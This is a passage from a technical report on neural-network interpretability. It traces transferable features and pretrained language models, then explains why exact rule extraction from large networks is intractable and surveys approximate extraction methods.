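Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013), in *DeCAF*, trained their own copy of AlexNet and announced that they would release its weights. They froze the weights, fed in pictures from other collections and recorded the activations of a late hidden layer with 4,096 neurons. For each new task, they trained only a linear classifier on these activations. Their program processed about 40 pictures per second without a graphics processor, so a laboratory could use the network without the hardware needed to train it.

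On Caltech-101, a standard set of object categories, the classifier reached 86.9% accuracy when trained on 30 pictures per category. The best earlier method, which combined five kinds of hand-designed features, reached 84.3%, and a two-layer convolutional network trained without ImageNet reached 65.5%. With one training picture per category, accuracy with the reused layers was 33.0%.

The gain was also modest for scenes, a task further from the original one, with 40.9% accuracy against 38.0% on a set of 397 kinds of place. It was larger for bird species. Donahue and colleagues took an existing program that locates the parts of a bird and replaced its hand-designed features with AlexNet activations, which raised its accuracy from 51.0% to 65.0%. The best competing method scored 56.8%.

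Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014), in *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, extended the test to more tasks. They used OverFeat, a public network with a structure like AlexNet's, and again took 4,096 activations from one layer. For classification, they trained a linear classifier on these activations. For retrieval, which means finding other pictures of the same building or object, they measured the distance between two pictures' activations. The table gives some of their scores out of 100.

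| Task | Activations alone | With extra processing | Best method without a deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (Pascal VOC 2007) | 73.9 | 77.2 | 71.1 |
| Indoor scenes | 58.4 | 69.0 | 64.0 |
| Bird species | 53.3 | 61.8 | 56.8 |
| Flower species | 74.7 | 86.8 | 80.7 |
| Retrieval: Oxford buildings | 32.2 | 68.0 | 81.7 |
| Retrieval: sculptures | 24.1 | 42.3 | 45.4 |

The extra processing for classification mainly added cropped, rotated and mirrored copies of each picture. Without it, the reused network beat the older methods in the table only on Pascal VOC, whose 20 object classes ImageNet more or less covers. Adding it let the network win on all four classification tasks. For retrieval, Razavian and colleagues also compared many patches of each picture, and the network then beat the older methods on three collections but did worse than them on the two in the table. The older methods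 had often needed elaborate, specialised programs, so even a narrow win was a strong argument for starting from a shared network.

### Which layers carry over

These experiments showed that a network trained on ImageNet was useful for other tasks, but not how much of each layer was specific to ImageNet. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues measured this layer by layer in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014). They randomly divided the 1,000 ImageNet categories into two halves, A and B, with about 645,000 pictures each, and trained an eight-layer network of AlexNet's design on each half. To test layer 3, for example, they copied the first three layers of network A, froze them, and trained five new layers above them on half B. If the combined network classified B as well as network B did, the copied layers were general enough for both tasks.

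Layers 1 and 2 passed this test almost perfectly. Layer 3 caused a slight drop in accuracy, and layers 4 to 7 caused a larger one, reaching 8 percentage points at layer 7. The random halves were similar tasks, since each contained about half of ImageNet's cats. When the researchers instead put man-made things in one half and natural things in the other, the drop at layer 7 was 25 points.

Part of the drop occurred even when the task stayed the same. As a control, Yosinski and colleagues copied the lower layers of network B, froze them, and trained new upper layers on B's original task. Accuracy still fell when they cut the network in the middle, particularly after layer 4 or 5. Neurons in neighbouring layers had adjusted to each other during training, and the new upper layers could not restore this fit while the lower ones stayed frozen. Separating these layers accounted for most of the loss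 at layers 3 to 5, and specialisation for the original categories accounted for most of it at layers 6 and 7. This also makes it hard to describe such a network one neuron at a time, because what a neuron in the middle contributes depends on how the next layer uses it.

The loss of accuracy disappeared when the copied layers kept learning. Fine-tuned networks were on average 1.6 points more accurate than networks trained on B from the start, and 2.1 points more accurate when they kept at least five copied layers. Control networks trained on B alone for as long did not improve in the same way, so longer training does not explain the gain. The result gave researchers a reason to start from someone else's weights even when they had plenty of data. The evidence for any single layer is somewhat thin because there were few networks, each of which took 9.5 days to train.

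It remains unclear how much AlexNet's design contributes without trained weights. Donahue and colleagues report that the design with random weights gave features about as good as traditional hand-designed ones, which would mean the design alone explains part of AlexNet's success. Yosinski and colleagues found that random weights in the first three or more layers reduced accuracy almost to chance. However, they tested on ImageNet, which is much larger than the Caltech-101 dataset Donahue and colleagues used, and their network with three random layers never trained properly, so other settings might have given a better result.

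### Word vectors and a general objective

Language researchers were sharing trained representations before AlexNet. In 2010, Turian, Ratinov and Bengio tested several sets of word vectors by adding them to existing programs that find names and phrases in text. The programs became more accurate, and the researchers put the vectors online. Collobert and Weston, and Mnih and Hinton, had also made vectors that people could download.

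Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, made this practical on a much larger scale with the method known as word2vec. They removed the hidden layer that earlier language networks had, because most of the computing time went into it. A simpler model represents each sentence less precisely but can learn from far more text. One version, CBOW, predicts a word from the average of the vectors of the four words before it and the four after it. The other, skip-gram, takes one word and predicts the words around it. It gives every word w an input vector v and an output vector u, and sets the probability of finding word o near word w to:

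p(o | w) = exp(u_o · v_w) / Σ exp(u_j · v_w)

The dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products. The sum below the line runs over every word j in the vocabulary. Training adjusts the vectors so that words that actually occur nearby get high probabilities. Words that appear in similar surroundings, such as "plumber" and "electrician", therefore end up with similar vectors. The correct answers come from the text itself, so nobody has to label anything.

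The sum takes a lot of computation, since a vocabulary can have from 100,000 to 10 million words. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) introduced a simpler task to replace it, called negative sampling. For each real pair, such as "plumber" and "pipe", the program draws a few random words, such as "sonnet" and "Tuesday". It then raises the score of the real pair and lowers the scores of "plumber" paired with each random word. With five random words, each step involves six comparisons instead of one for every word in the vocabulary. An optimised version of skip-gram could process more than 100 billion words in a day on one machine.

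The usual test was a set of analogies, such as "big is to biggest as small is to what?" The program subtracts the vector for "big" from the one for "biggest", adds the one for "small", and looks for the nearest word. Skip-gram vectors with 300 numbers per word, trained on 783 million words, answered 53.3% correctly. The vectors from Turian's group scored about 2%, but they were trained on only 37 million words. In a fairer comparison, with the same 320 million words and vectors of equal length, an older network with a hidden layer answered 23% of the meaning questions and 53% of the grammar questions correctly, while Skip-gram answered 55% and 59%. Skip-gram was therefore better at meaning even with the same training text, but much of its lead over the Turian vectors came from training on more text.

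Google released a vector of 300 numbers for each of 3 million words and phrases, trained on about 100 billion words of news. The vectors held 900 million numbers in total, 15 times the number of weights in AlexNet. No one had decided what any of the 300 positions should represent, and what the vectors contained became a separate research question.

Pennington, Socher and Manning at Stanford University released a rival set, GloVe, in 2014. They first counted how often each pair of words occurred near each other across the whole text collection. They then fitted the vectors so that the dot product of two words, plus a constant for each word, came close to the logarithm of the pair's count. The fitting minimized a weighted sum of squared errors, with less weight on very rare pairs. With 6 billion words of text and 300 numbers per word, GloVe scored 71.7% on the analogies, against 69.1% for skip-gram.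 The largest release covers about 2.2 million words and other strings, and Wolfram's *GloVe 300-Dimensional Word Vectors Trained on Common Crawl 840B* lists it at 658,805,100 parameters.

### ELMo, BERT and GPT-2

Word2vec and GloVe give "bank" the same vector whether the sentence is about rivers or loans. To get a representation that depends on the sentence, a user has to run a network on the text, so developers have to share the whole network.

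Peters and colleagues did this in 2018 with ELMo, which has about 94 million weights. ELMo is a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and carries its activations forward to the next. One half reads left to right and predicts the next word, and the other half reads right to left and predicts the previous one. Users feed in a sentence, take a weighted average of the layers' activations for each word, and add the result to the inputs of their own model. This improved the best existing systems on six language tasks. In coreference, for which Soon, Lim and Ng had trained a small model of their own in 2001, it raised the score of a leading system from 67.2 to 70.4.

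BERT and GPT-2 are transformers, a design Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. A transformer layer has two main parts. Attention lets each word's representation draw on those of other words, and the MLP block then processes each representation separately. In this report, a transformer's neurons are the hidden units of its MLP blocks.

Devlin and colleagues at Google trained BERT (2018) by masked-word prediction. In "She poured the ___ into a cup and added milk", the network has to fill the gap, and the words after the gap help it choose "tea" over "paint". The procedure selects about 15% of the words or word pieces in each text for prediction and hides most of them. BERT also learned to judge whether one passage follows another. The larger version has about 340 million weights and learned from 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. To use it, researchers add a small output layer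 and fine-tune all the weights on their own task. On GLUE, a collection of language tests, BERT scored 80.5, 7.7 points above the previous best.

OpenAI trained GPT-2 (2019) to predict the next word in a text. Given only the preceding words, such as "She poured the tea into a", the network assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training raises the probability of the word that follows in the text, here "cup". The largest version has about 1.5 billion weights and was trained on 8 million web pages. Radford and colleagues tested it without fine-tuning, and it beat the best earlier results on seven of eight datasets used to compare language models. On one of these, which tests guessing the last word of a passage, it raised the accuracy of language models from 19% to 53%. OpenAI at first released only a small version because of concerns about misuse, and released the largest in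 November 2019.

Davies and Khakzar (2024) argue in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that the general training objective made the main difference to interpretability. When most networks were classifiers trained on labelled data, researchers mainly asked why a network gave a particular answer to an input. Once networks learned from unlabelled data and served many tasks, researchers turned to what the networks had learned in pre-training. This account puts the turning point several years later than Mueller and colleagues do. The two accounts are compatible, because networks became hard to interpret with AlexNet, and pre-training on text later made a single network worth studying apart from any one task. For example, a description of BERT could be useful to everyone who had fine-tuned it, if the description still held after fine-tuning.

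### How much the networks grew

The next table begins with the pruned NeuroRule network from the previous section and ends with Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026. Neuron counts for the language models are calculated from their published layer sizes.

| Network | Year | Weights | Hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroRule, after pruning | 1995 | 17 | 3 |
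| AlexNet | 2012 | 60 million | about 650,000, with 9,568 different sets of weights |
| word2vec, Google's release | 2013 | 900 million | none |
| GloVe, largest release | 2014 | 659 million | none |
| ELMo | 2018 | 94 million | 16,384 recurrent units |
| BERT, larger version | 2018 | 340 million | 98,304 |
| GPT-2, largest version | 2019 | 1.5 billion | 307,200 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2026 | about 1 trillion | about 47 million |

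Neither column is a good measure of difficulty by itself. The word vectors have more weights than BERT, but they form a lookup table, and looking up a word gives 300 numbers with no further computation. AlexNet appears to have more neurons than GPT-2 because its makers counted each convolutional neuron once for every position in the picture. GPT-2 also reuses its neurons, applying them to each word of a text, but the usual count includes each neuron only once. Counted that way, AlexNet has 9,568 hidden neurons, and GPT-2 has about 32 times as many.

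Kimi K2.5 divides nearly every MLP layer into 385 blocks of 2,048 neurons. In each of these layers, every word passes through one fixed block and eight others that the network selects, so about 1.1 million of the 47 million neurons process it.

The inputs to each neuron changed as well. Hidden neuron 2 in the pruned NeuroRule network had two inputs, one for salary and one for age. A neuron in the largest GPT-2 has 1,600 inputs, none of them named.

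## Why does rule extraction become intractable as networks grow?

The pruned NeuroRule network had seven on-off inputs, so a computer could instantly test it on all 128 possible input patterns. Nobody can do the same for a network of AlexNet's size, and people often conflate three obstacles to extracting rules from such a network. First, there are far too many possible inputs to list. Second, some questions about a network have no known fast method of answering them, even if they don't require a full list. Third, a rule about pixels or pieces of words can be correct and short but still mean nothing to a person.

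### The number of cases

A neuron with n on-off inputs can receive 2ⁿ different input patterns. Each neuron in AlexNet's second fully connected layer takes input from 4,096 others. If we record only whether each input is zero or positive, there are 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ patterns, or about 10¹²³³. This undercounts the possible inputs, because a positive activation can have any size and the neuron's response depends on that size.

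Decompositional methods need only the combinations of inputs that are sure to switch a neuron on, and M-of-N rules state those combinations more briefly. A single 5-of-13 rule stands for 1,287 ordinary rules. This shortens only the way the rules are written, however. El Mekkaoui and colleagues note that M-of-N rules can be converted into ordinary ones, and converting this one produces all 1,287. For a neuron that switches on when at least half of its 4,096 equally weighted inputs are active, a single M-of-N rule would stand for about 10¹²³¹ ordinary rules.

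Substituting each hidden neuron's rules into the next layer's multiplies the number of rules. Suppose an output neuron activates when at least two of three hidden neurons are active, and each hidden neuron activates when at least five of its own 13 inputs are active. There are three ways to choose the two hidden neurons and 1,287 ways to choose five inputs for each, which gives 3 × 1,287² rules, or nearly 5 million. If three such networks feed another two-of-three neuron, the total is about 74 trillion rules for only 117 inputs. The rules could be left nested, as 13 short statements, but these would only describe the network neuron by neuron.

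Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, counted exact rules for some small networks. Their algorithm works forward from the inputs and combines the rules of each layer's neurons. If each of p neurons has n rules, there can be nᵖ combinations. Lal and Mithal avoid checking most of these by listing the features in the same order in every rule, so that two rules are compatible only if one is the beginning of the other. However, this splits some broad rules into several narrow ones. They trained networks with hidden layers of six and three neurons on four datasets and extracted the rules for a positive answer.

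| Dataset | Possible inputs | Different positive examples in the training data | Exact rules | Rules that match a training example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 108,864 | 1,793 | 12,802 | 553 |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 344 | 2,064 | 134 |
| Nursery admission | 12,960 | 6,663 | 280 | 242 |
| Cars | 1,728 | 414 | 182 | 163 |

For the income data, a network with nine hidden neurons needed about seven times as many rules as there were distinct positive training examples. A network of the same size for nursery admission needed only 280 rules, so the number of neurons alone does not determine how many rules are needed.

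Most of the income rules hardly matter in practice, because the 553 that match a training example agree with the network on 99.2% of test cases. For nursery admission, the shortened list agrees with the network on 98.5% of test cases, but on only 53.1% of the cases the network gets wrong. MofN's rules shared this weakness.

### Linear regions

Researchers call AlexNet's max(0, x) function ReLU. A neuron that uses it either outputs zero (off) or passes on its weighted sum (on). If we fix which neurons are on, each of the network's outputs is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A linear region is a connected set of inputs, as large as possible, on which the network follows one such formula.

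*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) calculates how many regions a network can have. A network with N hidden neurons has at most 2ᴺ on-off patterns, and so at most 2ᴺ regions. For 650,000 neurons, that limit has more than 195,000 digits.

A single hidden layer with few inputs stays far below the limit. With two inputs, each neuron splits the plane along a straight line and is active on one side. A set of n lines cuts the plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 regions, so 40 neurons give at most 821. With the same 40 neurons in four layers of ten, some choice of weights gives at least 25 × 25 × 25 × 56 = 875,000 regions, according to the formula of Montúfar and colleagues.

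The difference comes from folding, which means that a layer gives different inputs the same output. For example, two neurons can compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), which add up to the absolute value of x. This sum is the same for 3 and −3, so a later neuron that receives only the sum and switches on at x = 2 also switches on at x = −2. Each further layer can fold the space again, so whatever the later layers compute is repeated in more regions of the input space.

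These figures describe what a network could do with suitable weights. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) showed in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that with random starting weights, the average number of on-off patterns is at most the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of inputs, regardless of depth. In their experiments, the bound also held during training. For 40 neurons and two inputs it is 1,600, far fewer than the 875,000 above. But the bound doesn't help with images, because for AlexNet's 650,000 neurons and 150,528 inputs it is about 10⁸⁷⁵⁰⁰⁰, much higher than 2ᴺ.

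### Exact decision trees

*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) uses on-off patterns to rewrite a network as a tree that gives exactly the same outputs. The first fork tests whether the first neuron's weighted sum is above zero, the next fork tests the second neuron, and so on through the layer. The results determine which neurons are on, so each total in the next layer can be written as a weighted sum of the original inputs, which the next forks test in the same way. Each path ends in a formula for the output.

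Aytekin's simplest example is a network with one input and two hidden layers of two neurons, trained to square numbers between −2.5 and 2.5. Its neurons use a variant of ReLU that also has two straight pieces. Four neurons give a tree with 16 end points, but many of the paths contradict themselves, for example by requiring x to be both below −1.16 and at least 0.32. Five cases remain:

| Input x | Output |
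|---|---|
| below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −x − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

This is a good explanation because it shows that the network outputs 0.88 for −1 but 0.64 for 1, so it did not learn the symmetry of the problem. It also shows that the network outputs −0.22 for 0.1, although no square is negative.

The tree is readable because there are only four neurons and each fork compares a single number with a threshold. Aytekin points out that a first layer with 64 neurons would already produce 2⁶⁴ branches. Jaakkola and Lee note in *Locally Constant Networks* that M neurons are enough to represent a tree with 2ᴹ end points, so writing out the tree loses the network's compactness. For neurons with a smooth activation function, such as those in GPT-2, an exact tree would need infinitely many branches.

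Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, reduced the number of branches by building only those that training examples reach. On three small datasets, they compared their program, RENTT, with an earlier one that builds the whole tree. They extrapolated that with 10,000 hidden neurons, RENTT would need between 3 and 30 minutes and the earlier program about 6 × 10⁴⁹ years. The second figure is probably much too low, because it assumes that the time grows as roughly the 19th power of the number of neurons, whereas the full tree doubles in size with every added neuron.

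RENTT therefore avoids much of the counting problem, at least for small tables of data, and it can add a missing branch when a new input needs one. Its trees are still hard to read because each fork tests a weighted sum of many inputs. Monke and colleagues call them "possibly too complex to understand" and convert them into scores for the importance of each input. With AlexNet's inputs and outputs, a single end point would need 150,528 weights for each of 1,000 categories, or about 150 million in total, which is more than twice as many as the whole network has.

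Ordinary rules cannot replace the formulas at the end points either. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) proves that no finite set of if-then rules can fully determine the numerical output of a ReLU network unless that output is constant. The proof also covers M-of-N rules and rules whose conditions are weighted sums. Each such rule can only restrict the output to certain values on some set of inputs. Wherever the output changes with the input, one can rearrange its values inside a small box without breaking any rule, so a different network obeys the same rules. If only the winning category matters, rather than the exact numbers, a finite set of rules with weighted sums is enough, though it may be enormous.

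### Questions with no known fast answer

Users may not need the whole list of rules. A bank, for example, might only want to check one rule about its network, such as "no applicant with an income above 80,000 and no debts is refused". Running the network on a single applicant who meets those conditions and is refused would disprove the rule, but proving it requires showing that no such applicant exists among all possible inputs.

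Problems of this sort, where a "no" answer always has a short proof that is quick to check, belong to a class called co-NP. A problem is co-NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class, and co-NP-complete if it also belongs to the class. "Fast" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for co-NP-hard problems. This follows from the conjecture that P ≠ NP, on which the results below depend.

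Wurm proved that checking an extracted rule against a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. The proof turns 3SAT, a logic puzzle, into a network. The puzzle asks whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "A or B or not C". Wurm's network has a neuron for each clause, which outputs 1 when the clause is satisfied and 0 otherwise. With q clauses, the output neuron computes max(0, s − (q − 1)), where s is the number of satisfied clauses, so it reaches 1 only if all of them are satisfied. The rule "the output is always below 1" therefore holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so a fast method for checking rules could also solve 3SAT quickly.

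The same paper shows that checking a rule is hard because so many on-off patterns of neurons might contain a counterexample. Once we know which neurons are on, the check only requires solving a set of linear inequalities, for which fast methods exist. Wurm also found that it is co-NP-hard to decide whether a set of rules is free of contradictions, or whether it determines the output for every input.

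*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares types of model by how hard it is to answer questions about their individual decisions. The study considers only binary inputs.

| Question | Decision tree | One neuron | Network with hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs change the answer? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
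| Do these particular input values guarantee the answer? | Fast | Fast | co-NP-complete |
| Can some k of the input values guarantee the answer? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If some inputs are unknown, how many ways of filling them in give a "yes"? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

In an NP problem, a "yes" answer has a short proof, whereas in a co-NP problem a "no" answer does. #P contains the counting versions of NP problems. Researchers believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would remain hard even for a machine that could solve any NP problem instantly.

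For one neuron, the first question is easy because each input adds its own amount to the total. To change the answer by altering as few inputs as possible, we rank the inputs by how much each supports the current answer and alter those at the top. This method doesn't work for networks with hidden layers, because the effect of one input then depends on the others.

The table only partly supports small models' reputation for transparency. Finding the smallest set of values that guarantees an answer is hard even for a decision tree, and exact counting is hard for a single neuron. All four questions are already hard for networks with a small, fixed number of layers, so depth matters less than one might expect. Barceló and colleagues showed that the first question is harder for networks with 36 layers than for those with six, but they needed a finer analysis and further assumptions to do so.

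Extracted rules can also be hard to analyze. In *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) examined nine questions, including whether a feature ever affects the decision and whether raising an applicant's income could turn an approval into a refusal. All nine have fast methods for decision trees. (One asks for a set of values from which nothing can be dropped, which is easier to find than the smallest possible set.) Unless P = NP, none of the nine has a fast method for networks with on-off inputs or for plain lists of if-then rules. For example, if a list of rules defines spam, a message escapes the list only if it fails at least one condition in every rule. Finding such a message is a problem of the same kind as 3SAT.

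These worst-case results show that no method is fast on every network, but the networks in the proofs encode logic puzzles, and a network trained on photographs may be easier to check. The results also describe how the work grows with network size, so they don't show that any particular small network is difficult to check. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge the worst-case limitation and do not claim to have measured human understanding.

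Approximate answers often take much less computation than exact ones. If a network outputs "yes" for 30% of inputs, testing 10,000 random inputs will usually estimate that rate to within about one percentage point. The same test will almost certainly find no "yes" outputs if they occur for only one input in a billion. TREPAN can therefore describe common behaviour without solving a co-NP-complete problem, but its samples cannot guarantee that a rule has no exceptions.

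### Rules about pixels and word pieces

Even if someone overcame all these difficulties and extracted a short, exact rule from a network that classifies photographs, the rule might still be hard to interpret. For example, it might label a picture as a kite if the green value in row 112, column 87 is above 0.61 and the blue value in row 40, column 200 is below 0.2. Anyone could apply this rule, but it would not explain what those two pixels have to do with kites. The decision tree that classified handwritten digits from raw grey values had the same problem.

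Pixel rules are also likely to be numerous. If we shift a photograph of a kite sideways by one pixel, a person still sees the same kite, but a rule about particular pixels now tests different parts of the scene. Training on shifted copies of images encouraged AlexNet to ignore such shifts, and an extractor would need a separate rule for every position to express this.

Language models receive text as words and fragments of words, which at least have labels. A rule might classify a review as negative if the 14th piece is "ter" and the 31st is a comma. The "ter" could come from "bitter", "Peter" or "better", so a reader learns almost nothing from the rule, even if it is correct for every possible review.

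Rules could refer to hidden neurons instead of pixels, for example "if neurons 212 and 3,001 are both active, the picture shows a kite". This rule is useful only if somebody can say what the two neurons respond to. Towell and Shavlik's hidden neurons came with such descriptions, unlike those in AlexNet.

### What faster computers would change

In principle, a computer can work out every rule of a ReLU network, because the network has finitely many regions. In practice, faster computers extend what is possible only a little. A computer a million times faster could list the patterns of about 20 more on-off inputs in the same time, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. A method limited to 40 inputs could then handle 60, but the AlexNet neuron has 4,096. Faster computers help in the same limited way with the hardest cases of rule checking. Better algorithms can help more on the networks people actually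 train, as RENTT did by skipping unused branches.

At ten seconds per rule, a person would need about 36 hours to read the 12,802 rules for the income data, and a faster computer would not shorten that time. Fast answers to single questions would be more useful, because the bank could ask whether an applicant's postal area ever changes the decision without reading a list of rules.

That works because "postal area" is one of the inputs. Someone studying an image network is more likely to ask whether it recognises kites by the sky behind them. Nobody can answer that, however much computing power they have, until someone has defined "sky" in terms of pixels or found where the network represents it.

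## What can still be extracted from deep networks and transformers?

The hardness results concern complete, exact rules. They do not exclude approximate rules, rules about a single layer, or explanations of individual answers, and researchers have tried all of these on deep networks.

### Approximate rules through every layer

Most extraction methods of the 1990s assumed a single hidden layer. In *DeepRED* (2016), Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen extended one of these methods to deeper networks. They knew of no earlier tests of extraction on such networks.

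DeepRED works backward from the network's output. It runs the training examples through the network, records the activations in the last hidden layer, and grows a decision tree that predicts the network's output from them. One fork in the tree might test whether neuron 2's activation is above 0.5. DeepRED then grows another tree that predicts the result of that test from the activations one layer down, and continues until every test concerns an input. Finally, it substitutes the trees' rules into each other and deletes the contradictions, much as NeuroRule did for one hidden layer.

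The researchers tried DeepRED on five small networks with many settings. Of 141 attempts, 65 ran out of memory (10 gigabytes) or time (24 hours). One network separated handwritten 1s from other digits using 784 pixels and only 15 hidden neurons. DeepRED finished 4 of 21 attempts on this network, and it needed a pruning step that first removed pixels the network didn't need.

DeepRED's best result was on a network that determines whether an odd number of its eight on-off inputs are on. A decision tree fitted only to the network's answers did no better than chance on new inputs. DeepRED, given 150 of the 256 possible inputs, produced rules that matched the network perfectly. This was a favourable case, because Zilke and his co-authors had set the weights by hand. The network combines its inputs in small groups, so DeepRED needed only examples covering every combination within each group. Even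 so, it produced 128 rules with eight conditions each for a function that can be stated in one short sentence.

Merging the rules takes the most computation, because every substitution multiplies their number. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) presents ECLAIRE, an algorithm that avoids this by fitting rules from each hidden layer directly to the network's answer. For each rule, ECLAIRE then marks the training examples that satisfy all the rule's conditions and grows a single tree to predict those marks from the inputs. With the tree program used in the paper, the running time grows in proportion to the number of layers and at most with the cube of the number of training examples.

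They compared ECLAIRE with an improved DeepRED and with a pedagogical baseline, a tree fitted only to the network's inputs and outputs. The table gives each method's fidelity, with the average number of rules in brackets.

| Task | DeepRED | ECLAIRE | Inputs and outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, two relevant inputs out of ten | 88.1% (9,150) | 91.4% (87) | 53.0% (1) |
| Breast cancer, receptor status | 92.3% (4,141) | 94.7% (48) | 93.0% (22) |
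| Gamma-ray detection | 81.0% (5,143) | 87.4% (396) | 85.4% (58) |
| Particle detection (MiniBooNE) | 86.4% (263) | 94.6% (1,485) | 94.1% (151) |
| Letters of the alphabet | 4.1% (16,203) | 55.7% (1,219) | 60.3% (468) |

ECLAIRE clearly improves on DeepRED, but the case for using hidden layers looks weaker when ECLAIRE is compared with the baseline in the last column. On the three medical and physics tasks, the baseline came within about two points of ECLAIRE's fidelity with far fewer rules. Using the hidden layers helped greatly only on the artificial data, where the two relevant inputs are useful only together, so an ordinary tree finds no useful split. On the task of distinguishing 26 letters, DeepRED did about as well as guessing, and ECLAIRE's predictions matched those of a network with 192 hidden neurons only slightly more than half the time.

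*xDNN(ASP)* (Trieu and Son, 2026) continues this approach. It keeps each layer's rules separate in one logic program, so the rules do not multiply. Trieu and Son tested the method on two synthetic datasets, so it remains unclear how well it would work on the letters.

### A decision tree in place of the network

Hinton labelled hidden neurons in the 1986 family-tree network. But in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) wrote that "it seems wise to abandon the idea" of explaining a deep network through its hidden neurons.

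Their argument starts with a neuron's position in the network. We can work out which inputs activate a neuron in the first hidden layer and how a neuron in the last one affects the answer. In between, a neuron's causes and effects are both unlabeled activations. Its effect also depends on the rest of its layer, so it may have no fixed role. A deep network can also rely on a very large number of weak regularities in its training data, including some that occur only by chance in that sample, and we can't tell from the network which ones those are.

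Frosst and Hinton therefore trained a tree to imitate the network's answers by other means. At each fork of this "soft" tree, a filter assigns a weight to every pixel, and the probability of going right is:

p = σ(β(w·x + b))

Here w·x is the weighted sum of the pixels, b is a bias, σ is the S-shaped curve, and a larger β makes the choice more decisive. Each end point holds a fixed set of probabilities for the ten digits, and the tree uses the set at the end point the picture is most likely to reach. Training adjusts all the filters together, using targets that combine the correct labels with the network's output probabilities. Those probabilities contain extra information, such as how much a particular 7 looks like a 1.

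On handwritten digits, a tree of depth 8 trained on the labels alone was 94.45% accurate. Training it with the network's help raised its accuracy to 96.76%, but the network itself scored 99.21%, so the tree still made about four times as many errors.

The tree's explanations are only partly readable. Near the bottom of one smaller tree, where only 3 and 8 remain possible, the filter responds to the two areas that would close a 3 into an 8. But in the larger tree, a picture passes through eight filters with 784 weights each, so a full explanation of one digit involves 6,272 weights. Viewing the filters as images helps, but in many problems the weights can't be shown that way.

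The tree also explains only its own decisions. Frosst and Hinton acknowledge that it works in a completely different way from the network, and they report its accuracy but not its fidelity. Someone who can accept the extra errors could use the tree instead of the network, but it gives little help in understanding why the network made a certain mistake.

### Short rules for each layer

Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, tested whether this pessimism was justified by measuring how well short M-of-N rules can describe hidden neurons. Each rule describes one neuron in terms of the layer directly below it, using that layer's actual activations, so errors do not build up from one layer to the next.

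Activations can take any value, so the method first chooses a threshold for each neuron that divides "on" from "off". It picks the threshold that gives the most information about the network's answer, and then picks thresholds for the inputs in a similar way. It scores a rule with three quantities:

error: E = (1/|I|) · Σ |R(x) − N(x)|

complexity: C = log(M · choose(N, M)) / log(k · choose(n, k))

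loss: L = E + βC

In the first formula, R(x) is the rule's prediction for test input x, N(x) is the neuron's true state, both 0 or 1, and |I| is the number of test inputs, so E is the share of inputs on which the two disagree. In the second, choose(N, M) is the number of ways to pick M of the rule's N conditions. A 3-of-4 rule expands into four ordinary rules with three conditions each, so M · choose(N, M) is 12. The denominator is the same quantity for the most complex rule that a neuron with n inputs could have, where k is (n + 1)/2 rounded up, so the maximum complexity is 1.

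The constant β sets how much complexity adds to the loss. With β = 0.1, a rule with 2% error and complexity 0.5 has a loss of 0.07, and one with 4% error and complexity 0.1 has a loss of 0.05, so the search selects the second. To keep the search short, the algorithm ranks a neuron's inputs by the size of their weights and tries every M for the top one, the top two, and so on.

One neuron in the first layer of a clothing classifier takes input from 25 pixels. With no penalty on complexity, the best rule for this neuron was 5-of-13, with a complexity of 0.49. A moderate penalty produced a 3-of-4 rule, with a complexity of 0.14 and nearly twice the error. A high penalty reduced the rule to a single condition, with a complexity of 0 and about five times the error of the first rule.

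Odense and d'Avila Garcez then looked for rules in every layer of several networks trained on handwritten digits. Each network had two convolutional layers, a fully connected layer of 128 neurons, and a final layer with one output per digit. The hidden layers often had no rule that was both short and accurate, and the 128-neuron layer was the worst in the two networks trained directly on labels. Allowing longer rules did not always help. The researchers suggest that these neurons have many inputs that are individually too weak to include in a rule but together change the result.

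Their search could have missed better rules. On small networks, where they could compare it with a method that finds optimal rules, the accuracy of its rules was within about three percentage points of the optimal rules' accuracy at similar complexity. A poor search is therefore unlikely to explain all the failures, though nobody could run the optimal method on the larger networks.

The final layer was much easier to describe:

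| Dataset | Accuracy, no price on complexity | Complexity | Accuracy, β = 0.1 | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (Olivetti) | 100% | 0.03 | 99.9% | 0.024 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.6% | 0.7 | 98.7% | 0.06 |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 99.3% | 0.28 | 98.8% | 0.06 |

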